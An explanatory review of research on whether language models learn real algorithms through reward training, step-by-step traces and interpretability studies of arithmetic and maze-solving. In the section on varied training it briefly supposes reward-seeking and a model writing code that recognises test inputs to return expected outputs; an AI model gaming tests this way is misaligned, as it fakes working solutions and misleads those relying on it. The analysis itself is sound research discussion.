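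The effect is small, whereas the recurrent network that was also trained on correct internal states succeeded on graph problems. An important difference is that the recurrent network turned each state into symbols and used them in its next pass. In ORION, the extra networks decode the state during training, but the transformer does not receive their output, so it can learn to make the state decodable without using it to compute the next one. Feeding the decoded states back into the transformer after each operation would test whether this difference explains the results.

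## Training by reward on the final answer

Training by reward on the final answer doesn't supply the steps, so it reinforces any trace that ends in the right answer, whether the trace follows an algorithm or a shortcut.

A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right attempts, including any wrong steps they contain. If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from them.

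Whether this favours an algorithm or a shortcut depends on which earns more reward on the training problems. Suppose a share x of a model's attempts follow an algorithm that succeeds with probability a, and the rest use a shortcut that succeeds with probability b. If training simply copied attempts in proportion to their reward, the algorithm's share would change in each round by

Δx = x(1 − x)(a − b) / r̄,

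where r̄ is the average success rate. An algorithm that starts at 1% of attempts and succeeds 95% of the time, against 90% for the shortcut, needs 85 rounds to reach half of all attempts. If harder training problems cut the shortcut's success rate to 45%, it needs only seven.

Under the same formula, training can also favor the shortcut. If errors in long traces lower the algorithm's success rate to 85%, the algorithm's share shrinks, even if it is the only method that would work on larger problems. If the model never tries the algorithm, x stays at zero.

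The formula is a special case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on reinforcement learning. In its simulations, a trait that correlated with reward could spread even if it was not part of the reward function, but only if it was present at the start. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar result for competing strategies, in which training can make a correct strategy rarer if its rivals are more general.

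Unlike copying, real training adjusts shared weights, so rewarding one trace can also make the model better at executing the algorithm, which raises *a* as training goes on.

### A proof that reward can lead to step-by-step traversal

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which more than one method can earn the reward. The input lists the links of two separate chains of n points each, in any order, followed by a starting point. The model writes one point after another until it writes the last point of either chain, and it earns a reward of 1 if that point ends the chain containing the starting point.

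No transformer of fixed depth can solve this task for every n by answering immediately, unless TC0 equals NC1. With a trace, a single-layer transformer can solve it by following the links forward to the end. It can also step backward most of the time and forward only occasionally. As long as it almost never crosses to the other chain, it will eventually reach the right end, possibly after thousands of steps, and earn the same reward.

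Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training leads to the direct method under certain conditions. Their proof divides traces by whether they contain a long jump, a step that changes the distance to the end of a chain by at least two. After a long jump, the model is equally likely to finish on either chain. If h is the probability of at least one long jump, and S is the probability of finishing correctly without one, then

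P(right answer) = (1 − h)S + h/2.

Moving forward helps because a shorter walk leaves fewer chances to jump. But the model gets a useful signal only if it sometimes reaches the end without jumping. Suppose each step has a 20% chance of being a long jump. A model that walks straight to the end from two steps away avoids jumping 64% of the time. From forty steps away, it avoids jumping about once in 7,500 attempts, so its reward is almost a coin toss.

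This is why the training data need easy examples, meaning starting points near the end of a chain. Let c be the share of training problems that start within some fixed distance of the end. The theorem says that if c is above zero, the model takes each step forward with probability at least 1 − ε, from any starting point, after a training time of order

n² / (cε²).

For the model to walk n steps with few mistakes, ε has to be about 1/n, so the training time grows as n⁴, which is slow but feasible. If every training problem instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

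The positive theorem also requires the other training problems to be hard, with none of intermediate difficulty. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this condition comes from their method of proof, since training worked without it in their experiments.

Other assumptions matter more for what the model can be said to have discovered. It must prefer stepping forward to stepping backward before training starts, so reward strengthens a step it already takes. The network in the proof also chooses each step using only the links and the latest point, not the points it wrote earlier. It therefore cannot learn to stop after a familiar number of steps, a shortcut that Abbe and colleagues had to block with their inductive scratchpad.

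The theorem also treats each n separately. It covers starting points much further from the end than any in training, but not chains with more points, which would need a network with more weights. So it proves that a model can learn to repeat a step more times than it had to in training, which is only part of running an algorithm on inputs of every size.

### Easy problems in language-model training

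Ran-Milo and colleagues then trained two language models on systems of arithmetic equations, rewarding them for finding the correct value of one variable and for using the required output format. They sorted the problems by how much reasoning each one needed. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started with only general training, while the other model had already learned from traces of easier problems of the same kind.

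| Starting model | Levels in reward training | Accuracy on the hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15 only | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 10 | 91.6% |
| Trained on easier traces | 20 only | 43.2% |
| Trained on easier traces | 1 to 20 | 84.8% |
| Trained on easier traces | 1 to 17 | 78.7% |

Qwen did much better at level 15 after training on levels 1 to 10 than after training on level 15 itself. More variety in the data does not explain this. Including easy problems still improved accuracy substantially in a separate comparison where the researchers fixed the number of difficulty levels, the share of problems at the hardest level and the training budget.

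The paper describes training on hard problems alone as a complete failure. The theorem predicts almost no change from this training, so the result fits the theorem only if the models scored about 53% and 43% before the reward training.

Language models trained only on very simple equations failed on the hardest ones. This is another departure from the theorem, whose proof allows a training set of only easy problems. Unlike the network in the proof, a language model can read its whole trace and may learn habits that suit short solutions.

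To see which method the trained Qwen model used, the researchers gave it problems whose relevant variables formed a single chain. Another language model checked 100 of its correct solutions and classified 98 as tracing the chain back from the queried variable and then computing the values forward. This is fairly good evidence that the model used a procedure on problems it solved. It doesn't show that training by reward produced the procedure, because Qwen may already have tended to use it before that training.

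### Harder problems of the same kind

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested reward training on a wider range of mathematics. They wrote 40 programs that generate problems in arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems at a time. They then tested it on harder versions of the training problems (exploratory generalisation), problems that combine two trained skills (compositional generalisation), and problems that need a different method from the one that worked in training (transformative generalisation).

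In the exploratory tests, the model trained on difficulty levels 1 and 2 and then faced harder problems. The gains varied widely:

- On logic puzzles, accuracy started at 30% and rose by 61 points at the trained levels and 53 points on harder puzzles.
- On geometry problems, it started below 15% and rose by 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 on harder ones.
- On finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%. Training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy at level 5 unchanged at 3%.

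Mistakes in long division could explain the last result, which is otherwise surprising because Euclid's method for common divisors is short, famous and the same for numbers of every size. The scores count only final answers, so they don't distinguish a model that lacks the method from one that makes mistakes in the divisions it requires. The logic puzzles are better evidence that reward can teach something that works beyond the trained difficulty, though only one or two levels beyond it.

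The transformative tests are weaker evidence about algorithms than they may seem. In one example, the model trains on counting the five-letter words that can be formed from a few given letters, which it can do by listing cases. The test replaces the numbers with a general n, so the model has to count all words and subtract the impossible ones. After training, accuracy on most tests of this type was near zero. But a model that had learned the case-by-case method perfectly would also fail, because learning one method doesn't teach it when to switch to another.

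Reward training did lower accuracy on one transformative test, a set of matrix-rank problems that required a new method. The untrained model had done unusually well on these problems.

### Combining skills learned separately

The compositional tests resemble the experiments on new combinations of known steps, except that the model is not given traces to learn from. Sun and colleagues trained the model on two skills separately and tested it on problems that needed both. It improved greatly on the separate skills, but in almost all cases the improvement did not carry over to the combined problems.

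The tests deliberately require more than applying one skill after the other, and some require steps that training did not include. In one example, the training problems ask for the common divisor of two whole numbers and for the real roots of a polynomial, and the test asks for the greatest common divisor of

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4.

The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that finds the real roots of both polynomials and looks for shared ones will miss it. Failing this problem is therefore poor evidence that the model cannot reuse the steps it learned.

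Studies with simpler combinations have had better results, but they disagree about what the model needs beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026) that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. *Select and Improve* (2026) summarises their result as showing that reward can teach a model to compose basic skills it already has.

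The results in *Select and Improve* only partly agree. Each problem has several parts, and the result of one feeds into the next. Each part is a calculation in a finite field, a number system in which results wrap around as on a clock. *Select and Improve* first trained models on given solutions, then used rewards on problems with three to five parts. Reward training greatly improved accuracy on these longer problems if the given solutions included two-part problems. It didn't help if they included only single calculations, even though the model had all the separate skills.

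The theorem about chains suggests a way to reconcile the two studies. In *Select and Improve*, the reward stage contained no two-part problems, so a model that had never chained calculations had to get at least three parts right to earn any reward. It may have needed easier problems during reward training rather than worked examples beforehand. Adding two-part problems only to the reward stage would test this.

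*Composition-RL* (2026) did use short combinations in the reward stage. It joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became an input to the other, and then tested models on chains of three. The table gives average accuracy over eight attempts:

| Model size (parameters) | Reward training on single problems | Reward training with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
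| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The models trained on single problems already solved 40% to 70% of the chains, so they could combine problems to some extent. Training on pairs made them more reliable at one additional link, which is a smaller achievement than learning to combine skills from scratch. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills was not always enough for the combined tasks.

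Errors can also depend on how the operations in an expression are arranged. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Models trained by reward generalised to more numbers and to forms of expression absent from training. They learned balanced expressions, such as (9 − 4) × (8 − 6), before deeply nested ones. Expressions nested on the right, such as 9 − (8 ÷ (6 − 4)), remained difficult even compared with others of the same depth.

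A systematic search through all expressions would not have this weakness. The order of writing may explain it. In (6 − 4) × 8 − 9, the model can work out each result as it writes, but in the right-nested expression it has to write "9 −" before writing the part that gives the number to subtract. If so, the model is choosing expressions by partial lookahead, much as direct-answer models seem to do with carries.

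### Whether the base model could already do it

Reward can only reinforce attempts that the model makes, so it may add little to the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning. Yue and others argue this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained by reward did better at k = 1, but base models caught up with or overtook them when k was large.

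If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. If one correct attempt is enough, it scores 5% with one attempt per problem and 99.9% with 128. A trained model that solves four-fifths of the problems 90% of the time, and never solves the rest, scores 72% with one attempt and 80% with 128. Training has made the model far more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

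Yue and others found that base models could already produce the reasoning paths that their trained versions use, and that six training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model on traces from a stronger one, could add new patterns. *MS-TTRL* (2026) also reports that earlier studies found lower performance after training at large k, where a model gets many attempts at each problem, and suggests that training concentrates probability on fewer successful paths.

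However, pass@k measures whether a model succeeds at least once in k attempts, not whether it reliably follows an algorithm. A base model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a fifty-step procedure about once in 200 attempts, so it has a roughly even chance of completing it at least once in 128. If training raises per-step accuracy to 99.9%, the model completes the procedure 95% of the time, even though the base model could already produce every successful trace.

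A model can also get the right answer by luck. In the task with two chains, a model that jumps around at random is right half the time and almost certain to be right at least once in ten attempts. Comparisons at large k therefore require checking the traces as well as the answers, especially when there are few possible answers.

A stronger challenge to Yue and others comes from problems that the base model never solved. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) created a set of programming tasks called DELTA. Some use a new language based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tapes they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept tapes containing a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

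Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. Training on 742 of them with a reward only for fully correct programs failed, because there were almost no successes to reinforce. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, but training with this reward alone also stalled. After about 100 updates, fewer than one program in 10,000 was fully correct.

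Training worked when it began with a partial-credit warm-up and then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 updates after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then accuracy suddenly rose, and the final model solved all 100 test puzzles.

This is good evidence that reward training can teach a model a method that the base model had almost no chance of using, though that chance may not have been zero. If each test puzzle got 128 attempts, the 12,800 failures are consistent with a success rate of about 0.02%. Each training update used 768 attempts, so 450 updates would produce about 70 successes at that rate. Pass-or-fail training from the start failed, which suggests that the true rate was lower or that occasional successes were too scattered to help.

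Unlike the final reward, the partial credit also showed which attempts were closer to working, though not how to write the program. This method is harder to apply to a task such as parity, where a nearly correct rule can still score 50%.

The perfect score comes from new puzzles in the family used in training, so it alone does not show that the method works for sequences of every length. In DELTA's transfer tests, many of which involve simulating bouncing balls, trained models did well on harder variants and recombined skills, although accuracy dropped as problems became more complex. They did poorly when a problem needed a qualitatively different solution.

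*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues, against Yue and others, that reward training with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning ability beyond the base model's. Together with the theorem and DELTA, this suggests that the outcome depends heavily on whether a model can earn some reward early in training.

### More varied training

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures which training pressures make a model's traits more common. They say these measurements give researchers a shared way to test arguments that are now mostly qualitative.

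One such argument is that more varied training may favour strategies that work across environments, where an environment is a kind of task with its own way of awarding reward. Most of the experiments above used one kind of problem at a time, but developers usually train models on many.

To see why this could happen, suppose there is enough computing power for a million attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a rule that works only there can benefit from all of them. If they are split evenly among a hundred environments, such a rule can benefit from only 10,000, while a strategy that works everywhere can still benefit from all million. This assumes that practice in one environment carries over to the others.

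*Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model of the same question, applies this reasoning to reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts accordingly. In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate no matter how rare it is at first, as long as the training is varied enough. The training must be more varied if reward-seeking starts out rarer.

A strategy that works across environments may not be the algorithm the trainer intended. For example, a model that can see the tests for its programs could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. This works for sorting lists, converting dates and finding routes, so varied training could favour it over a real sorting algorithm, which helps with only one of those tasks.

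By the same reasoning, column addition is a local skill, because it works only on sums. Adding a hundred unrelated tasks without more computing power would leave less practice for it. Varying the length of the sums and their carries should instead favor column addition over narrower rules that work on only some sums. An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the number of attempts fixed and varying the number of tasks and the range of problem sizes independently.

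## Tests that alter the network or the written steps

Two models can give the same answers to every problem anyone has tried and still follow different procedures, as the quus argument shows. Researchers can get a different kind of evidence from an intervention, in which they change part of the computation and check whether the answer changes as it would if the model followed a proposed procedure.

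Suppose a model solving 478 + 356 has written "8 + 6 is 14, so write 4 and carry 1" in its trace. A researcher changes "carry 1" to "carry 0" and lets the model continue. If the model runs column addition from its trace, it should now add 7 + 5 + 0, write 2, and finish with 824. If it gets the answer directly from the question, its answer should still be 834. Researchers can run the same test on the network's activations by overwriting a vector instead of a word.

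Interventions can mislead too. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have had a second copy of the information. If the model fails completely, the edit may have produced activations that never occur in normal use.

### Neurons that answer arithmetic problems

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four pretrained models, including Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out intermediate steps. To find which parts of a model matter, they ran it on that prompt and on an unrelated one, such as "21 + 17 =", then copied the activation of one part from the second run into the first. A part is important if the copy makes the original answer, 158, less likely or the unrelated prompt's answer, 38, more likely.

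In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position. The feedforward networks in the second half of the layers then produced the answer. When the researchers kept only the important parts and set everything else to its average activity, the right answer kept 96% of its normal score. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough. These tests used only problems the model already solved, and the 96% is not a measure of accuracy.

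Most of the important neurons responded to patterns a person can describe, such as an even first number or an answer between 150 and 180. A program compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that fit each candidate rule, and counted a match if the overlap exceeded 60%. It matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule.

When Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons for a rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons for several of the rules that applied to a particular problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer for the rules that applied reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they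 examined. They found no sign that the model had first learned some other method and then replaced it.

When the model got a problem wrong, more neurons matched the problem, on average, than when it got one right, but together they gave slightly less support to the correct answer. The mistakes therefore did not come from a shortage of rules. A system that adds up the support from its rules can fail in this way.

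The knock-out tests are good evidence that these neurons act as local rules and that the model needs them. But as with Othello-GPT, a short description might still generate the rules. Llama3-8B also reads and writes each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has no separate digit columns to work through. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model with one token per digit might work differently.

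### A compact method for modular addition

Small networks can learn something much closer to an algorithm. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock. With a modulus of 113, for example, 100 + 20 is 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small transformers trained on this task turn addition into rotation around a circle. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps for adding a and b with modulus p:

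1. Choose a frequency ω = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number, and represent a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa). Do the same for b.
2. Combine them with the identity cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb), and the matching identity for the sine.
3. Score each possible answer c by cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c. With one frequency and a modulus of 113, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The networks therefore add up scores from several frequencies, since a wrong answer that nearly ties at one frequency usually scores poorly at another.

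Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing particular frequencies from the network's computation and checking the effect. They also found that during training, the network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built the rotation method, and finally removed the memorised answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), accuracy on new sums jumps only in that last phase, so the general method is already in the weights while the network still fails the test. A low test score at one moment therefore doesn't prove that a network has no algorithm.

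A table for modulus 113 would need 12,769 entries, while the rotation method can be described in three lines. Each network handles only one modulus, so it doesn't work for problems of every size, but that description explains all its answers. These networks write no trace, so a network can learn a compact method without one.

Training conditions affect which method a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier studies found different circuits (sets of network parts that do a particular job) when the training settings changed. It is also unclear how far the result applies to large models. Baeumel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and Tegmark, which found that language models also add using a version of the rotation method. Nikankin and colleagues regard these periodic patterns as only part of what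 those models do. The two accounts may describe some of the same neurons, because a neuron whose activity repeats every ten numbers looks as if it follows a rule about last digits.

### More evidence on the lookahead rule

The one-column lookahead rule for carries is short, like the rotation method, but it is wrong on some sums. To test whether Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B look further ahead, Baeumel and colleagues trained probes to read the digits of the answer from the models' activations as the models wrote the first digit. The probes read the units digit with less than 24% accuracy at every layer, compared with 10% for guessing. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the models do not use the units at that point. But a model would only need to represent whether the units produce a carry, which it could do without representing the units digit of the answer, so a probe for the carry would have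 been a better test.

Sums of more than two numbers provide stronger evidence. With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, so looking one column ahead doesn't determine the carry when the total of the column ahead ends in 7, 8 or 9. Baeumel and colleagues predict 88% accuracy on the first digit, again treating all column totals as equally likely. With random digits, 30% of totals end in 7, 8 or 9, so the prediction should be 85%. As the number of operands grew, the models' accuracy fell roughly in line with the rule, though it was somewhat lower than predicted for sums of eight to eleven numbers.

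Llama-3 showed the same weakness, even though it writes three digits per token. On six-digit sums, its accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply when a carry started in a column the rule ignores and passed through the one column the rule checks. These tests examined the models' behaviour and what their activations contain, but none of them changed the activations. They therefore show that the rule fits the models' errors, but not that the models compute it.

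### A method that stays after the traces are gone

Those studies examined models that answer immediately. To find out what traces add, researchers need to compare the internals of networks trained with and without them. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for multiplying two four-digit numbers, using transformers with only two layers and four attention heads per layer.

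One network trained only on problems and answers. A second started with full traces, and each round of training removed eight more tokens from the start of every trace until only the problem and answer remained. Researchers call this implicit chain of thought because the model has to carry out internally the steps it used to write. A third network never saw a trace but received an additional training signal, described below.

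| Training | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|
| Problems and answers only | Under 1% |
| Traces that gradually disappear | 100% |
| Problems and answers, with an added loss on running sums | 99% |

The first network solved only about 1% of its own training problems, so it failed even to fit the data. A network with 12 layers did no better. But Bai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a two-billion-parameter model reached 95%, so this kind of training does not always fail.

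To see what the task requires, number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and let sₖ be the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k. If rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column before, the running sum for column k is

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁.

The digit to write is the last digit of ĉₖ, and the remaining digits are the carry. For 12 × 34, ĉ₀ is 2 × 4 = 8, so the last digit of the answer is 8. Then ĉ₁ is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the model writes 0 and carries 1. ĉ₂ is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. The middle digits of an eight-digit product are the hardest because they depend on many pairs of digits and on the carries from the positions to their right.

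The network trained on disappearing traces had a structure that matches this calculation. In the first layer, each attention head attended to one pair of digits at a time, and the network stored information about their product at an earlier position in the text. When the network wrote a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attended to the positions storing the products for that column. A simple probe could also read the running sum much more accurately from this network's activations than from those of the network trained on answers alone.

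The network represented digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. A digit's corner therefore gives its remainders after division by 2 and by 5, which together identify the digit. This arrangement resembles the circles that networks use for modular addition. The network trained only on answers had no such pattern. It learned to produce the three lowest digits of the answer and the highest one, but never the four in between.

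Bai and colleagues suspected that this network was stuck because nothing in its training led it to collect distant pairs of digits. They tested this by adding a loss that trained two second-layer heads to make the running sum readable. Accuracy rose to 99%, and the network developed a similar but not identical attention pattern. This is the study's closest thing to a causal test, since most of its other evidence comes only from observing attention and activations.

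The multiplication study is the most direct evidence that training on traces can leave an organised method in the weights, which the model still uses when it writes no intermediate steps. However, the third network learned almost as well without traces, so a training signal about intermediate results seems to be necessary, and traces are only one way to provide it.

The network's method also differs from the one in the traces. A trace for 12 × 34 works row by row, adding 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, while the network collected pairs of digits column by column. So the network did more than compress the written procedure, but nobody has shown that it found a fully general algorithm. Training and testing both used four-digit numbers, and a fixed network cannot store and retrieve products for numbers of every length without writing something down.

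*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) disputes the claim that multiplication is hard because it depends on distant digits. Wei argues that the distance comes from writing the numbers in a line. If the products of all pairs of binary digits are laid out in a grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A 321-parameter network, applied repeatedly to the grid, learned the rule for these steps from numbers of two to six bits and made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

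Wei supplied much of the algorithm, because the grid already contains the products and training gave the correct next state at each step. The results from the other networks, which included small transformers, are more informative. These networks predicted single steps perfectly in training but failed when they had to apply the step repeatedly to larger grids. Perfect accuracy on single steps therefore does not show that a network has learned the rule behind them.

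### A circuit for carrying out written steps

A model that does write its steps must find the right information for each one. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (*Iteration Head*, 2024) trained two-layer transformers to write the state of a simple process after each input. For parity, the input 1101 gives the trace 1, 0, 0, 1. To write the third state, the model needs the second state, which it has just written, and the third input digit.

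They worked out how two attention layers could do this and then found the same pattern in trained models:

1. The first layer finds the marker at the end of the input. By comparing its own position with the marker's, the model can work out which step it has reached.
2. The second layer fetches the input digit for that step.
3. The feedforward network combines the digit with the latest state and produces the next state.

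Cabannes and colleagues call this circuit an iteration head. Accuracy stayed perfect when they blocked all attention except these two routes, but fell almost to chance when they blocked either of the two.

The circuit also separates fetching from updating, as an algorithm would. The researchers trained a model to copy its input, then retrained only the second feedforward network on parity. It reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data, so the attention pattern it had learned for copying also worked for parity. They first trained another model on a task that looks harder, in which each new state is the old state times the input, plus 1, modulo 11. That model then learned parity in under 30 passes, for a total of fewer than 300, compared with about 1,000 when training on parity alone.

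This is strong evidence that training on traces can produce a reusable step, but it doesn't always produce this one. Smaller models sometimes fetched only every second position and used those to recover the digits in between. Even a one-layer transformer learned to write correct traces for parity, so it must have used a different circuit. With small vectors and inputs of up to 32 digits, direct-answer models did better than models with traces, because adding up a few digits was easier than working out positions. All the models used a separate learned vector for each position, so the circuit would probably fail beyond the lengths in training, even though its logic works for any length.

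### Traces from the wrong problem

If a trace helps because the model follows the algorithm in it, training on the wrong traces should remove the benefit. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores cells in order of the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance left. Each line of a trace records a cell and these two distances, so a program can check every line.

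They trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some saw only the solution, some also saw the correct trace, and some saw the correct solution with a trace from a different maze. The table gives the share of new mazes for which the model wrote a legal path to the goal:

| Training mazes | Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
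| No loops | No loops, same generator | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| No loops | No loops, long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| No loops | Open caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Random walls | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Open caves | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

A swapped trace contains no information about the maze the model has to solve, so following A\* cannot explain the benefit. Improvement after training on an algorithm's traces is therefore not evidence that a model has learned the algorithm, although it is often treated as such.

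The model trained on correct traces may still depend on what it writes. On mazes like those in training, 97.7% of its correct paths came after a fully valid A\* trace when the mazes were loop-free, and 81.1% when they had random walls. The swapped model shows only that a model can reach the answer another way. A more direct test would be to swap the correctly trained model's traces at test time and check whether its paths change.

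Following a trace can also hurt accuracy, which may explain why the swapped models did better on caves. One wrong line in an A\* search can send a model that relies on the trace to the wrong place, but it can't mislead a model that has learned to ignore the trace. An experiment in which the researchers swapped only some of the traces fits this explanation. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. A model can learn to use traces that are always right or to ignore traces that are always irrelevant, but neither strategy is reliable when the two are mixed. Valmeekam and colleagues similarly conclude that consistency matters more than correctness.

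Rewarding only the final answer moved models further from the algorithm, as one would expect. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on correct traces for mazes with random walls solved 89.1% of those mazes, up from 56.2%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The researchers also tested the model on mazes that needed longer traces than those in training. A model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, 35.0% of those that needed 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, and 16.2% of those that needed 4,000 to 4,500. If errors occurred at a constant rate per token, accuracy in the two longer ranges would have been around 50%. Valid traces also became rarer, even among correct answers. The model had imitated A\* well within the training range but had not learned to run it reliably on longer problems.

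Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that traces may work like mumbling to jog one's memory. If so, the extra text makes the right answer easier to retrieve, whether or not the text describes a method. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, argues against interpreting traces as a record of reasoning.

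### Dots in place of steps

An even more extreme test replaces the trace with meaningless text. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) uses a task called 3SUM. The model receives a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0.

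On lists of twelve strings, a small transformer that answered immediately got 66% right, close to guessing. A transformer that first wrote a row of dots got 100%. The dots have no meaning, but each one gives the network another position at which it can compute something, such as the sum of one pair of strings. To check that the network used them, Pfau and colleagues froze all but its last attention layer and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98% with about 60% of the original number.

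The text of a trace can therefore be irrelevant to the computation a model does while writing it. But dots can't replace every kind of trace. A transformer that writes polynomially many dots can still solve only problems in TC0, because it never reads back a result it has written. Dots work for 3SUM because the network can check all the pairs at once. They probably don't work for tracking five objects through a series of swaps, which most theorists believe is outside TC0.

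Models also had difficulty learning to use the dots. The successful models trained on a mixture of dots and written traces whose steps could all run in parallel. Models that trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% on a slightly longer version of the task. When steps in the written traces depended on earlier results, as they do in ordinary reasoning, eight of nine models gained nothing from dots.

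Pfau and colleagues noted that the commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did not benefit from dots on common tests. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), however, found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% on questions that require finding a word and then a letter in it. On questions that require adding two recalled facts, 50 dots raised accuracy only from 21.1% to 24.1%. Filler helped only when it came after the question. This is expected if the extra positions do useful work, because positions before the question cannot attend to it. The gains are modest, so hidden parallel work is unlikely to account for most of what long traces achieve.

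A common reply to both the dots and the swapped traces is that a trace can carry the state of a computation even if its English meaning is misleading. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues this on the grounds that tokens connect one run of the network to the next. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) gives some evidence for it. Stripping the traces to numbers and symbols had little effect on accuracy in arithmetic and similar problems. Replacing written numbers with special tokens that stored the same values also worked, and did even better on five-digit multiplication, but it did worse when the tokens had to store larger numbers. Accuracy in these tasks seems to depend on the intermediate results, not the wording around them. However, this reply doesn't explain the swapped traces, because their numbers belong to another maze.

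### Steps that hardly affect the answer

In a real reasoning model, researchers can test each step of a trace separately. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in one step, told the model to give its final answer immediately, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The average size of the two changes is the step's score:

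score = ½(|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

The first part shows whether the answer depends on the step, and the second shows whether the step can lead to the answer when the rest of the trace is unreliable. Steps that scored 0.005 or less, a change of at most half a percentage point, counted as decorative. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Many of these steps were intermediate calculations, and in some the model appeared to check its work.

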